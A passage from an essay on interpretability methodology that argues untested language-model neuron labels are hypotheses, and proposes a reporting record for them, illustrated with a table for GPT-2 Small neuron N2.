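Arguably, a label used only to decide where to look doesn't need to be validated. Leavitt and Morcos would largely agree, since they call intuition an indispensable first step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* explicitly uses untested labels to generate hypotheses. Its pipeline labelled circuits for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, a language model rated them, and people reviewed ten, of which two seemed interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and groups of features labelled as being about rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model continued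 with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. If the river labels were wrong, a follow-up experiment could easily show it.

This reply is weaker for neurons that a search misses. A researcher who follows up a misleading label will probably notice the problem, but won't examine a neuron that never appears in the results. A search for labels about arithmetic would miss the neuron for sums ending in 1, because its label is about "and". Huang and colleagues found that, for most of their tasks, choosing neurons by label was little better than choosing at random. Researchers should therefore also rank neurons by activation or by effect on the output, and check a random sample of those whose labels don't match the search.

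The reply also applies only while people treat the label as a guess. It justifies Balogh's March table, which came with a warning, but not his April inference about concrete reference, which uses the label as a premise.

### A reporting format

A short record that stays with the label would make it harder to mistake a guess for a finding. It should give the exact claim, the corpus and firing threshold, the tests and their effect sizes, the rival explanations they ruled out, and the claims that remain untested. Effect sizes need a measure of noise, such as the one Wilam computes for his concept profiles. Here is the record for N2, based on what Balogh reports:

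| Item | Entry for N2 |
|---|---|
| Unit | GPT-2 Small, layer 11, neuron 2 |
| Label | "Clausal continuation" (April 2026), previously "general punctuation" (March 2026) |
| Exact claim | Response: N2 fires inside clauses and is silent at clause boundaries |
| Source of the label | A few words, including "and", "but" and "also" in mid-clause |
| Corpus and threshold | 512,000 tokens of WikiText-103; activation above 0.1 or below −0.1; fires on 88.4% of tokens |
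| Tests of the label | None reported |
| Effect sizes | None reported for the label. At this threshold, lift cannot exceed 1.13 for any category |
| Rivals excluded | None. Open rivals include particular words, common words, position in the sentence, and how predictable the next word is |
| Claims not tested | That the label holds outside Wikipedia; that N2 promotes words that continue a clause; that the model needs N2 to track clauses |
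| Result that would count against it | On new text, N2's input z is no lower at clause boundaries than at other tokens of similar frequency and position |
| Status | Hypothesis |

Anyone who reuses a neuron's label should copy its status and threshold too. In pseudocode or a circuit diagram, a researcher could call the neuron "N2" and add the comment "possibly clausal continuation, untested". If the label later fails a test, the researcher can change the comment without rewriting the program.
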